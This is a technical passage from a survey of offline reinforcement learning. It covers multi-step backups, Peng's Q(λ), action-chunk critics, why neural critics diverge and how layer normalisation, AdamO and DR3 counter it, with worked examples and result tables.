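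*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the completeness assumption with the assumption that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with states and actions. Its method first learns a model of the environment, then minimises the Bellman residual under that model. If concentrability holds, a small residual implies a small value error. But in high dimensions, the guarantee improves slowly with more data. For a task with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, like HalfCheetah, and a smoothness index of 1, halving the guaranteed error takes about 2⁴² times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the paper's lower bound, which applies to any method, the corresponding factor is 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

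### Backups that span several steps

The recursion suggests a more practical way to reduce accumulation, which is to use fewer backups. An n-step target adds up n logged rewards before it uses the critic:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿQ(s_n,a′)

Here s_n is the logged state n steps later, and a′ is the learned policy's action there. Each backup now carries errors back n steps, so a residual of 0.1 builds up to at most 0.1/(1−γⁿ). At γ = 0.99, five-step backups reduce this limit from 10 to about 2, and 50-step backups reduce it to about 0.25. These figures assume that the residual stays at 0.1, but it may not, because sums of several rewards are noisier targets.

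*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of backup length on a task called combination-lock. The task has a row of states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The logs covered both actions evenly in every state, so missing actions could not explain a failure.

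The researchers compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. The comparison favours the 64-step version in one respect, because its log consisted of runs of 64 correct or 64 wrong actions, so a correct first action was always followed by the best possible continuation.

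The main drawback of n-step targets is that the learned policy chooses only the last action, while the behaviour policy chose those in between, and in most logs the two policies differ. Suppose action A leads to a state where a good second action earns 10 and a bad one earns nothing, and the behaviour policy picks the good one 10% of the time. Action B leads to a certain 5. Ignoring discounting, one-step Q-learning values A at 10, because its target uses the best second action. A two-step target uses the rewards that followed A in the log, which average about 1 however much data is collected, so the learner prefers B.

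This bias also accumulates. If each logged action is worth 0.5 less than the learned policy's choice, the four intermediate actions in a five-step target lower the target by about 1.95, and repeated backups raise the total to about 40. That outweighs the 8-point reduction in accumulated residual, but the reduction would be worthwhile if the logged actions were nearly as good as the learned policy's.

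*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify, and calls for work on the tasks and datasets for which shortening is safe.

### Peng's Q(λ)

Importance sampling can correct the bias by weighting each logged sequence by how likely the learned policy is to produce it, relative to the behaviour policy. This requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are often unknown. The weights also multiply across actions, so if the learned policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each of four actions, the sequence gets a weight of 16.

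Peng's Q(λ), which Peng and Williams proposed in 1994, uses λ to adjust the bias without correcting it. It averages n-step targets of every length, with weight (1−λ)λ^(n−1) on length n. With a fixed log, the result is the value function of a mixture policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. Each round multiplies the error from the initial guess by γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), compared with γ for one-step backups.

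For γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.1 and a behaviour policy whose actions cost 0.5 each, the trade-off looks like this:

| λ | Average backup length | Factor per round | Limit of accumulated residual | Value lost to the behaviour policy's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | 5.1 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 45 |

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the bias is less of a drawback offline than online. One-step learning has the correct value function as its target, but distribution shift can prevent it from learning that function. Moving the target towards the behaviour policy's values makes overestimation less likely, because the log contains direct evidence about those values.

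Their algorithm, CPQL, combines this update with a penalty on high estimates for the learned policy's actions. They prove that, ignoring sampling error, the mixture policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. They also bound how far it falls short of the optimal policy. One part of the bound grows with λ and with the difference between the behaviour policy and the optimal one. The other shrinks as λ rises, but can become very large if the learned policy differs greatly from the logged behaviour. The trade-off is much like the one in the 2019 bound, and it favours a large λ when the logged behaviour is good. Kim and Oh report that CPQL consistently outperformed single-step methods on D4RL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than its one-step counterpart.

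### Action chunks

A critic can also take a sequence of actions as input. Such a critic, Q(s, a₀, …, a_(h−1)), estimates the return from carrying out a chunk of h actions and then continuing with another good chunk. The logged rewards come from exactly the actions in the input, which removes the mismatch in n-step targets. In the earlier example, A followed by the good action and A followed by the bad one would be separate inputs, with values of 10 and 0.

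Choosing actions in chunks shortens the bootstrapping chain, but it commits the agent to several actions without reacting to what happens. There are also far more possible chunks than single actions, so the log contains a smaller share of them. These methods usually generate candidate chunks by imitating the log and use the critic to choose among them. If outcomes are random, some bias can remain in the value estimates. For example, if the controller that produced the log steered left only after a gust from the left, "left" chunks will look better in the log than they would be if the agent chose them in advance.

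Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue against using the same chunk length in every state. A robot arm can safely plan many steps ahead while moving through empty space, but it has to react at every step while grasping an object. Their method, AQC, trains critics for several chunk lengths and chooses a length at each state.

One argument against comparing the critics' raw values is that the shortest chunk tends to win. When rewards are rare, the value of a k-step chunk is roughly γ^k times the value of the state it reaches. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.99 for one step and 0.85 for 16, which favors the shorter chunk if the states reached are about equally valuable. With exact values, a state 15 steps closer to the goal would be worth enough more to offset the discount, so the problem occurs only when the critics miss this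 difference.

AQC instead measures how much better a chunk is than the behaviour policy's average chunk of the same length, and divides the difference by γ^k. In states where no chunk has a real advantage, this makes the choice close to random rather than biased towards short chunks. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier methods on two sets of robot tasks, OGBench and Robomimic.

Its comparison methods also include a test of plain n-step targets. Flow Q-learning (FQL), a one-step offline method, succeeded in 37% of attempts across 25 OGBench tasks after offline training, while a version with n-step targets succeeded in 27%. The n-step version did better only on the hardest group of tasks, which involves moving four cubes. It succeeded in 7% of attempts there, compared with 0% for the one-step version.

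### Longer backups on very large logs

Park and colleagues studied much larger logs and four harder simulated robot tasks from OGBench: two button puzzles, a humanoid maze, and a task that involved picking up and placing eight cubes. Scripted controllers performed random subtasks to generate up to a billion transitions for each task. The agent had to reach specified goals, and the researchers removed some goals that might have required generalising beyond the log.

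The cleanest comparison uses SAC+BC, a version of SAC that also trains the policy to imitate logged actions. The researchers ran it with one-step targets and with n-step targets, using 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks, and kept the network size the same. They also tested SHARSA, which divides the problem into two levels. The upper level proposes 32 subgoals similar to states reached n steps later in the log, and picks the one its critic scores highest. The lower level imitates logged actions that led to such a subgoal. The critic works in n-step jumps and is trained only on logged subgoals.

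Average success rates at the end of training were:

| Task | Transitions in the log | One-step SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 puzzle | 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 4×5 puzzle | 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 4×5 puzzle | 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| 4×6 puzzle | 1 billion | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 10 million | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| Eight cubes | 100 million | 0% | 0% | 36% |
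| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 21% |

One-step learning on the 4×5 puzzle did not improve with a thousand times more data. Making the networks about 35 times larger, up to 591 million parameters, wasn't enough to master the tasks either. With a discount of 0.999 and values between 0 and 1, a residual of only 0.001 could build up to an error of 1, the whole range. With 25-step backups, the same residual could build up to an error of at most 0.04. Contrastive RL, which estimates values without bootstrapping, scored 84% on the maze with 10 million transitions, which also fits the explanation that errors build up through bootstrapping.

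However, longer backups needed a lot of data. With a million transitions, the usual size of a D4RL dataset, the n-step version failed on the 4×5 puzzle but the one-step version did not.

Accumulated value error doesn't explain the results with eight cubes. N-step SAC+BC never succeeded, while a two-level policy that only imitated the log, with no critic, succeeded 27% of the time with a billion transitions, slightly more than SHARSA. Park and colleagues attribute this kind of gain to the policy's own horizon, since the right action is harder to learn for a distant goal than for a nearby subgoal.

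None of the methods mastered all four tasks, and SHARSA's score on the cubes fell when the log grew from 100 million transitions to a billion. Park and colleagues note that SHARSA and n-step methods assume that short stretches of the log are close to optimal. The scripted controllers that generated their logs moved between random subtasks but carried out each one fairly competently, so the logs fit that assumption.

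## Why a critic can diverge, and how normalisation and optimiser changes prevent it

The limits on accumulated error hold only while the Bellman residual stays small. With a neural network, the residual may grow, because an update that moves an estimate towards its target also moves the target. If the target moves further than the estimate, the gap between them widens with each update, and the critic's values can grow indefinitely. This can happen even if every reward is zero and the network can represent the correct values exactly.

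### The deadly triad

A critic can diverge when it combines three things that Sutton and Barto called the "deadly triad" in their 2018 textbook: bootstrapping, function approximation (which makes estimates share parameters), and off-policy data (which come from a policy other than the one being evaluated). A neural critic that learns from a fixed log usually has all three.

Removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data prevents divergence, at least in simple settings. If the critic is a table, each update changes only one entry. Without bootstrapping, the targets are fixed numbers and training is ordinary regression. With on-policy data, bootstrapped training provably converges for a linear critic, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies the lack of a fixed objective as the root cause of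 divergence. Small enough gradient steps on a fixed loss reduce it, but a bootstrapped update also changes the targets, and therefore the loss.

Leemon Baird published the best-known example of a diverging critic in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The critic values outer state i at w₀ + 2wᵢ and the inner state at 2w₀ + w₆. Setting every weight to zero gives the correct values, but if training updates all six states equally often, the weights grow without bound.

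The shared weight w₀ causes the divergence. When the inner state's discounted value is higher than an outer state's value, an update at the outer state raises w₀, which also raises the inner state's value. The inner state's own update lowers w₀, but at γ = 0.99 its TD error is only 1% of its value, and there are five outer updates for every inner one. An agent following the policy would reach the inner state after one step and stay there, so almost all on-policy updates would lower the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this difference between on-policy and off-policy updates to explain why TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its own games, succeeded with bootstrapping and function approximation. Baird's remedy was to minimise the Bellman residual directly, which guarantees convergence, though to a different solution.

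### Divergence with a single weight

A smaller example, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997, needs only one weight, w. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use it to explain the mechanism. The first state has a feature of 1 and the second a feature of 2, so the critic values them at w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, all rewards are 0, and the correct weight is 0. Suppose training updates only the first state, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1:

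target = 0 + 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w

TD error = w − 1.98w = −0.98w

new weight = w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

The update raises the first state's value by 0.098w, as intended, but it raises the second state's value by twice as much. The weight and the size of the TD error both grow by 9.8% per update. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

If the second state leads back to itself, an update there lowers w by 0.4%, so it takes 24 of them to undo one update at the first state. On-policy data would provide enough of these updates if the agent stayed in the second state long enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the same kind of two-state chain, with 99% of the data coming from the first state. Zero is still an equilibrium, but after any small disturbance, updates push the critic away from it.

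Van Hasselt and colleagues also looked for divergence in deep networks by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called it "soft divergence" when an estimate exceeded this bound. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and in 33% of runs where a target network chose the next action but the current network evaluated it. Runs where the target network evaluated the action were the most stable.

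No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. The one-weight example behaves similarly if the critic has a second learnable parameter, u, and values each state at w × (feature + u). Its values first grow and then return to zero. Adding parameters didn't reliably prevent divergence, though, since larger networks diverged more often on Atari. Targets that summed more rewards before bootstrapping made soft divergence less common. All these agents kept collecting data, so divergence may be worse when learning from a fixed log.

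### What target networks change

A target network delays the feedback from an update to its own target, but in the one-weight example it doesn't remove it. If the target network's weight stays fixed at w′ until regression converges, the critic's weight becomes 1.98w′. Copying that weight to the target network makes the next target 1.98 times as large, so with a copy every 1,000 updates, the weight nearly doubles between copies. Moving the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic after every update, as in the earlier training recipe, slows the growth from 9.8% to about 0.45% per update.

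Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, work out when the delay helps. For a linear critic, the matrix γΦ′ − Φ determines whether training is stable. Φ is the average product of a logged pair's features with themselves, and Φ′ is the average product of the next pair's features with those of the logged pair. Training converges if the matrix's eigenvalues are negative, as they always are with on-policy data. In the one-weight example, Φ is 1 and Φ′ is 2, so γΦ′ − Φ is 0.98, which is positive and fails this condition.

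With a constant learning rate, which is more usual in practice, a target network can make training converge where direct updates would diverge. Fellows and colleagues prove this for nonlinear critics and off-policy data, but the guarantee requires a well-chosen interval between target network updates and, in general, a form of ℓ2 regularisation. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, as in much of the classical theory, a target network does not affect whether training converges.

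### How updating one input moves another

The one-weight calculation extends to a neural network through the neural tangent kernel. For each input x, here a state-action pair, let ∇Q(x) be the list of slopes of the critic's estimate with respect to its parameters. The kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

G(x′,x) = ∇Q(x′) · ∇Q(x)

A small gradient step that raises the estimate at x in proportion to G(x,x) also changes the estimate at x′ in proportion to G(x′,x). In the one-weight example, the slopes are 1 and 2, so updating the first state's estimate changes the second state's estimate twice as much.

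Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, use this kernel to track the TD errors over a whole log. Let X be the logged state-action pairs, X* the next states paired with the critic's highest-valued actions, and u the list of TD errors:

u = Q(X) − r − γQ(X*)

One gradient step with a small learning rate η changes the estimates by

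change in Q(X) = −ηG(X,X)u

change in Q(X*) = −ηG(X*,X)u

Here G(X,X) and G(X*,X) are matrices that hold the kernel value for every combination of inputs. Putting both changes into the definition of u gives

new u = u + η[γG(X*,X) − G(X,X)]u = (I + ηA)u

where A = γG(X*,X) − G(X,X).

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors across the log that A rescales without changing its shape. If its eigenvalue is λ, each update multiplies that pattern by 1 + ηλ. A pattern with a negative λ shrinks when η is small, and one with a positive λ grows until it dominates the rest. For complex eigenvalues, the sign of the real part determines whether the pattern grows or shrinks. In the one-weight example A is 0.98, which gives the multiplier 1.098 again.

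Yue and colleagues call the growth self-excitation and the largest eigenvalue of A the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. The term −G(X,X) cannot cause growth, since it describes ordinary regression towards fixed targets. The bootstrapped term can cause growth if updates at logged pairs strongly affect the values of the next actions. Such a strong effect is closely related to feature co-adaptation, in which the critic's internal representations of consecutive pairs become similar. When the next actions are close to the logged ones, A is roughly −(1−γ)G(X,X), and the errors don't grow.

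To test SEEM, the researchers trained TD3, the actor-critic algorithm that introduced clipped double Q-learning, on D4RL data with different discount factors. The critic's estimates eventually passed a million in the runs with a positive SEEM and not in the others. Within a run, SEEM rose with the estimates.

### How fast the values grow

When a linear critic diverges, its output grows exponentially, and a deep network's output grows faster because the kernel grows too. In a network with L layers and ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), multiplying every parameter by p multiplies the output by about p^L and the kernel by about p^(2L−2). Yue and colleagues checked this on a three-layer critic that was already diverging. Multiplying its parameters by 5 multiplied the output by 124.99 and the kernel by 624.99, compared with predictions of 125 and 625.

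So the larger the values, the faster they grow. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps, the size of the TD errors follows

size of u ∝ 1/(1 − cληt)^(L/(2L−2))

where t counts updates and c is a constant. The denominator reaches zero after a finite number of updates. For two layers the exponent is 1, so the reciprocal of the error falls in a straight line, which makes it possible to predict when training will crash.

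The experiment used a toy task because the final explosion on D4RL was too quick to record. An agent moved around a plane in steps of 0.01, with eight possible actions and no rewards. The log had 100 random state-action pairs. A line fitted to updates 450 to 500 reached zero at update 605. When training continued, the network's parameters and outputs stopped being valid numbers at that update.

Most critics use Adam, an optimiser that prevents the sudden crash but not the divergence. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which keeps steps from growing with the gradient. During divergence, each parameter eventually changes by about the same amount per update, so the parameters grow linearly and the values grow as t^L, where t is the number of updates and L is the number of layers. As predicted, the values of the three-layer critics on D4RL rose as t^3.

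As the critic's values grew, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the allowed range. A ReLU network without normalisation is close to linear far from its training data, and the kernel, which measures how much an update at one input changes the estimate at another, grows in proportion to the distance to a faraway input. In a two-dimensional illustration, an update at (0.1, 0.2) moved the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the estimate at (0.1, 0.2). Raising the values of logged actions therefore raises the values of extreme actions even more. The policy then selects those extreme actions, and their values enter the next targets.

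The theory assumes a very small learning rate. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the policy's actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values stop changing. Yue and colleagues saw this in all their D4RL experiments but couldn't explain it. They also left out imitation penalties and averaged target networks, both common in offline training. Their results explain the mechanism well, but the exact threshold for divergence will differ in an algorithm that uses either.

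### Why layer normalisation makes influence local

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a hidden layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) both become about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Making an input ten times larger therefore no longer makes the layer's output ten times larger.

Without normalisation, the kernel between a logged action and an increasingly extreme one grows without bound. Yue and colleagues prove that layer normalisation keeps it below a constant in a two-layer network. In their illustration, the kernel peaks at the updated point and falls with distance. Smaller kernel values between logged and extreme actions should also shrink the bootstrapped part of A, although the researchers present this as an intuitive explanation, not a proof. Layer normalisation also made the linear critic converge in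 Baird's counterexample.

The main test used AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. The researchers started from Diffusion-QL, which has a flexible policy and a penalty for departing from logged actions. Its average score over six tasks was 29.6 at the end of training, and adding layer normalisation to the critic raised it to 73.1. The headline score of 80.8 also required training the policy more often on transitions from successful trips.

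Without normalisation, Diffusion-QL often learned a good policy and then lost it. On one medium maze, its best score during training was 79.8 and its final score was 0. The best checkpoint doesn't help much in a real offline problem, because finding it requires testing policies in the environment.

The imitation penalty alone could not solve this on the large "play" maze. With a weak penalty, the policy did fairly well at first, but the values diverged and its score fell to zero. A penalty 20 times stronger made the policy follow the poor logged behaviour too closely to get out of the maze, and the score stayed at zero. With layer normalisation, the weak penalty gave stable values and good performance.

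Layer normalisation made a larger difference when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept random fractions of the transitions in nine D4RL datasets from the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d tasks. In a 1% sample, the critic usually gets no direct training at a transition's next state, because the transition that started there has usually been removed. Values diverged on such samples for all the standard algorithms they tested, including those designed to give low values to actions missing from the data. CQL is one of those designed this way, and layer normalisation raised its combined score over the nine datasets from 50 to 300. The score of TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to TD3, rose from 70 to 228. These are still poor results, since 300 is an average of only 33 per dataset. On the full datasets, normalisation made little difference.

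Other common regularisers were less useful. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units, did almost nothing to prevent divergence on a Walker2d dataset. Weight normalisation, which controls the size of a layer's weights, helped somewhat. Batch normalisation, which uses averages over a batch of inputs, kept SEEM low at first, but it later rose and the values oscillated. The scores of Diffusion-QL on the two large mazes show a similar order:

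| Normalisation in the critic | Large maze, "play" log | Large maze, "diverse" log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Weight | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer | 72.7 | 66.5 |

The position of the normalisation mattered too. On the "play" log, normalising only the first one or two of the three hidden layers gave a score of 0.

Batch normalisation probably failed partly because logged actions and the policy's actions have different averages, but the critic and target network share one set of statistics. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that training was stable, and performance better than without batch normalisation, when the critic used stored running averages to score the actor's actions. Using the current batch's statistics instead made performance much worse. The poor scores in the table may therefore be partly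 due to how the layer was set up.

Layer normalisation can also replace a target network in some cases. In tests on Hopper and Walker2d with fresh data, SAC scored near zero without either, but with layer normalisation and no averaged target network it did as well as the standard version. But in offline tests on 10% and 50% of the data, target networks and double critics each helped, and adding layer normalisation to both improved results further.

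Stability doesn't always bring higher returns. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) compared 32 pairs of SAC runs on Walker2d, one plain and one with layer normalisation, using fresh data and an unusually high number of critic updates per step. A detector for runaway values flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalised ones. But in pairs where it flagged neither run, the normalised run ended with about a third of the plain run's return. The lower return may be specific to this setting, but it is a reason to check returns as well as value estimates.

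### AdamO

The optimiser offers another place to intervene. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, first derive a stability condition for Adam. Adam uses a running average of past gradients, so the next TD errors depend on the current errors e and the previous errors e_prev:

new e = [(1+β)I + η(1−β)S]e − βe_prev

Here β, usually 0.9, controls how slowly older values lose weight in the average. S is the same as Yue and colleagues' matrix A, except that its kernel includes Adam's scaling of each parameter. Putting the current and previous errors into one vector turns the equation into repeated multiplication by a single, larger matrix. Qiao and colleagues prove that the errors shrink to zero exponentially if and only if every eigenvalue of that matrix is below 1 in absolute value. If the learning rate is small enough, this holds whenever every eigenvalue of S has a negative real part.

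In the one-weight example, with Adam's scaling fixed at 1, the larger eigenvalue is about 1.064. The averaging slows the growth from 9.8% to 6.4% per update, but the weight still diverges.

To turn the condition into something an optimiser can influence, the researchers prove that S is stable if

γ‖Φ‖‖Φ*‖ + ‖ΦᵀΦ − I‖ < 1

Φ contains the critic's gradients at the logged pairs and Φ* its gradients at the next pairs, both after Adam's scaling. The bars denote the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The first term limits the strength of the feedback through the targets. The second is zero if the gradients at the logged pairs all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, in which case a small update at one pair leaves the critic's values at the others unchanged.

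This condition can't hold if the log has more transitions than the critic has parameters. A critic with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 parameters on HalfCheetah, while a standard D4RL log has about a million transitions. The paper gives a weaker condition for such cases.

The gradients aren't directly adjustable, so AdamO works on the weight matrices instead. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of any vector, so it doesn't amplify the values passing through a layer. For a weight matrix W with at least as many rows as columns, AdamO adds a correction in the direction

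−W(WᵀW − I)

This correction scales W down in directions where W stretches vectors and up in directions where W shrinks them. A penalty added to the loss could have a similar effect, but Adam would mix the penalty's gradient into its running averages, which would distort later updates. AdamO therefore computes the ordinary Adam step first and applies the correction separately.

A strength κ sets the correction's size relative to the Adam step, and a budget limits how much of the step's reduction in TD loss the correction can cancel. With a budget of 0.05, it can cancel at most 5% of that reduction, to a first approximation. If it would cancel more, AdamO scales it down.

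Replacing Adam with AdamO in TD3+BC's critic raised the average score from 29.6 to 66.1 on nine locomotion datasets of only 10,000 transitions each. On pen-human, where a robot hand manipulates a pen and the log comes from human demonstrations, the score rose from −4.1 to 83.1. The gains were smaller for stronger methods. ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, improved from 63.8 to 70.8 on the locomotion datasets but fell from 26.2 to 25.6 on the robot-hand tasks.

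A comparison with normalisation makes AdamO's contribution look more modest. These are average scores for TD3+BC with each change made separately:

| Change to the critic | Nine locomotion tasks | Six AntMaze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| Weight normalisation | 35.1 | 25.6 |
| Batch normalisation | 42.8 | 28.6 |
| Layer normalisation | 59.7 | 38.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 61.2 | 37.9 |
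| AdamO | 66.1 | 41.6 |

Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Spectral and layer normalisation achieved most of the improvement with almost no extra training time, while AdamO increased the time for a million updates from 144 to 172 minutes. The researchers tuned AdamO's strength, κ, separately for different groups of tasks, with values from 0.0001 to 1, and used only three to five random seeds. With IQL, a method that trains only on logged actions, spectral normalisation beat AdamO on several tasks. The paper reports that AdamO improved IQL's score on pen-human from 79.1 to 89.8 in one table and from 75.1 to 99.8 in another.

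Measurements during training support the proposed mechanism. On pen-human with Adam, the largest real part among the eigenvalues of S reached the order of 10¹⁶ as the critic failed. AdamO kept it near zero. Zero is the boundary between stability and instability, so this shows that AdamO prevented the growth but is weaker evidence that it made S clearly stable.

The stability condition is local, meaning that it treats the next actions, the gradients and Adam's scaling as fixed and describes what happens to small changes from there. It doesn't explain how training reached that point.

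Target networks complicate the condition further. Qiao and colleagues account for an averaged target network by multiplying the feedback term in S by τ, the fraction by which the target network moves towards the critic after each update. They report that this matched observed convergence much better. However, this adjustment assumes that the target network has almost caught up with the critic. In the one-weight example with τ = 0.005, the formula gives 0.005 × 1.98 − 1 = −0.99, which predicts convergence, but the weight actually grows by about 0.45% per update. An exact analysis would also have to track the gap between the two networks.

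### Mixing the critics of several agents

Cooperating agents introduce another source of feedback. Each agent can have its own critic, but training needs one joint value for the team. The simplest choice is to add up the critics' outputs. A mixing network can instead combine them nonlinearly, so it can represent cases where the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. In a two-step game with a safe reward of 7 and a risky reward of up to 8, agents trained with a sum chose the safe option, while agents trained with a mixing network found the better, risky one.

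Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that this flexibility can cause divergence even on expert data. In a task where two agents share control of a four-legged robot, separate critics and summed critics remained stable. But across random seeds, the values from a nonlinear mixer grew exponentially and its loss rose by several orders of magnitude.

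They attribute the instability to the mixer, which can amplify errors in the individual critics. Its Jacobian, J, contains the slopes of the joint value with respect to each critic's output. They argue that updates become unstable when γ‖J‖ is above 1, and that the actors make this worse by moving towards actions with inflated values. The condition is only a rough guide. For a plain sum of two critics, ‖J‖ is √2, so γ‖J‖ is about 1.4 at γ = 0.99, yet the summed critics were stable in the experiment.

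The proposed fix, scale-invariant value normalisation, subtracts the batch's average joint value from both the estimate and its target, then divides both by the batch's average deviation from that mean. The subtraction cancels in the TD error, so the method in effect divides the critic's squared loss by the square of the deviation. If values become ten times as spread out, this divisor becomes 100 times as large. The best-fitting solution stays the same because training treats the average and the deviation as constants. The method also normalises the values used to train the actors.

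Normalising only the actors' side slowed the growth, while the full method stopped it and reached returns similar to those in the expert data. Yue and colleagues' equation suggests that the critic's part of the fix shouldn't be enough on its own, because dividing the loss by a positive number slows the growth of an unstable error pattern but doesn't change the sign of its eigenvalue. Normalising the actors may therefore be important to the result. Lee and colleagues note that their test tasks have frequent team rewards and relatively weak interactions between agents, so it remains open whether normalisation would be enough where coordination matters more.

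## What the squared temporal-difference loss does to the critic's features

A diverging critic is easy to detect because its estimates grow far beyond any possible return. But training can also fail while the average estimate stays level and the TD errors stay small. One explanation involves the critic's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The final layer takes a weighted sum of these features, Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is the feature vector. When two state-action pairs have nearly the same features, the critic can't give them very different values, and updating one value also changes the other.

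### Co-adaptation on two Atari games

In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) measured the dot product φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′) between the features of successive state-action pairs. They call its growth during training "feature co-adaptation". The dot product rises if the two feature vectors point in more similar directions or get longer.

The researchers trained critics on a random 1% of the transitions that a DQN agent had stored while learning two Atari games. They compared four training schemes:

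| Scheme | Next action in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on logged returns | None (no bootstrapping) | Settled at a low value |
| Offline SARSA | The logged next action | Settled at a low value |
| TD-learning | Drawn from the behaviour policy | Kept growing |
| Q-learning | The highest-valued action | Kept growing |

Under Q-learning, the dot products became extremely large while the average estimate stayed fairly stable. TD-learning eventually became unstable and produced wrong values.

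Offline SARSA also uses bootstrapping, so bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the growth. Offline SARSA and TD-learning both estimate the value of the behaviour policy, and their targets should agree on average, but only TD-learning can use out-of-sample actions. The behaviour policy supports these actions, so a method that only keeps the learned policy away from unsupported ones can still have this problem.

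### Why noisy updates favour similar features

A large critic can reach zero TD error on every logged transition in many ways. Kumar and colleagues worked out which of these solutions are stable when updates are noisy, as they are in training with random batches.

Let g be the critic's list of slopes, ∇Q, at (s,a), and g′ the same list at (s′,a′). If the parameters are a small distance ν from a solution, one update with learning rate η gives approximately

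new ν = ν − ηGν + noise, where G = Σ g(g − γg′)ᵀ

The sum runs over the log, and the term −γg′ accounts for the moving target. In some directions, Gν pulls the parameters back towards the solution. But a critic with more parameters than the log has transitions also has directions in which Gν is zero, so nothing cancels the noise. There, the noise combines with the curvature of the network to push the parameters steadily one way. The push stops only where a certain function R is flat. Under the simplest model of the noise,

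R = Σ (‖g‖² − γ g·g′)

R is an implicit regulariser. Training favours low values of R although it is not a term in the loss. (The exact result treats g′ as a constant when differentiating R.) The first term also arises in ordinary regression with noisy labels, where it favours small slopes and tends to help generalisation. The second term is specific to TD-learning, and its minus sign means that a larger dot product lowers R. For the final layer's weights, the slopes are the features themselves, so g·g′ becomes φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′).

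The formula also suggests why it matters whether the next action is in the log. Suppose a logged pair has a slope vector of length 1, and the next pair has one of length 5 in the same direction. If the next pair is not in the log, R has no penalty on its length, and the transition contributes 1 − 0.99 × 5 = −3.95. Increasing the length from 5 to 10 lowers this to −8.9. If both pairs are in the log and each leads to the other, they contribute 1 + 25 − 0.99 × (5 + 5) = 16.1, and longer vectors soon make R larger. When every next pair is also in the log, R is at least (1−γ) times the sum of the squared lengths, so training favours short vectors, much as regression does.

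Co-adapted features can prevent a linear critic from converging. Kumar and colleagues prove that it won't converge if

Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s,a)

At γ = 0.99, this happens once the sum of the dot products between the features of successive pairs is about 1% larger than the sum of the squared lengths of the logged features. The result is only a guide for deep networks, because their features change during training.

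To test whether good solutions are unstable in practice, the researchers started DQN and CQL from a critic that performed well and had small dot products. With further training on the log, performance fell immediately and the dot products rose, while the training losses stayed generally small. Overestimation is a less likely explanation because CQL already lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

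The theory assumes a particular noise model and zero TD error across the log. Yue and colleagues object that the critic's loss is rarely close to zero in practice. They attribute similar symptoms to how networks without normalisation extrapolate.

### The DR3 penalty

The remedy in *DR3* is to add the dot products to the loss:

total loss = original loss + c₀ Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′)

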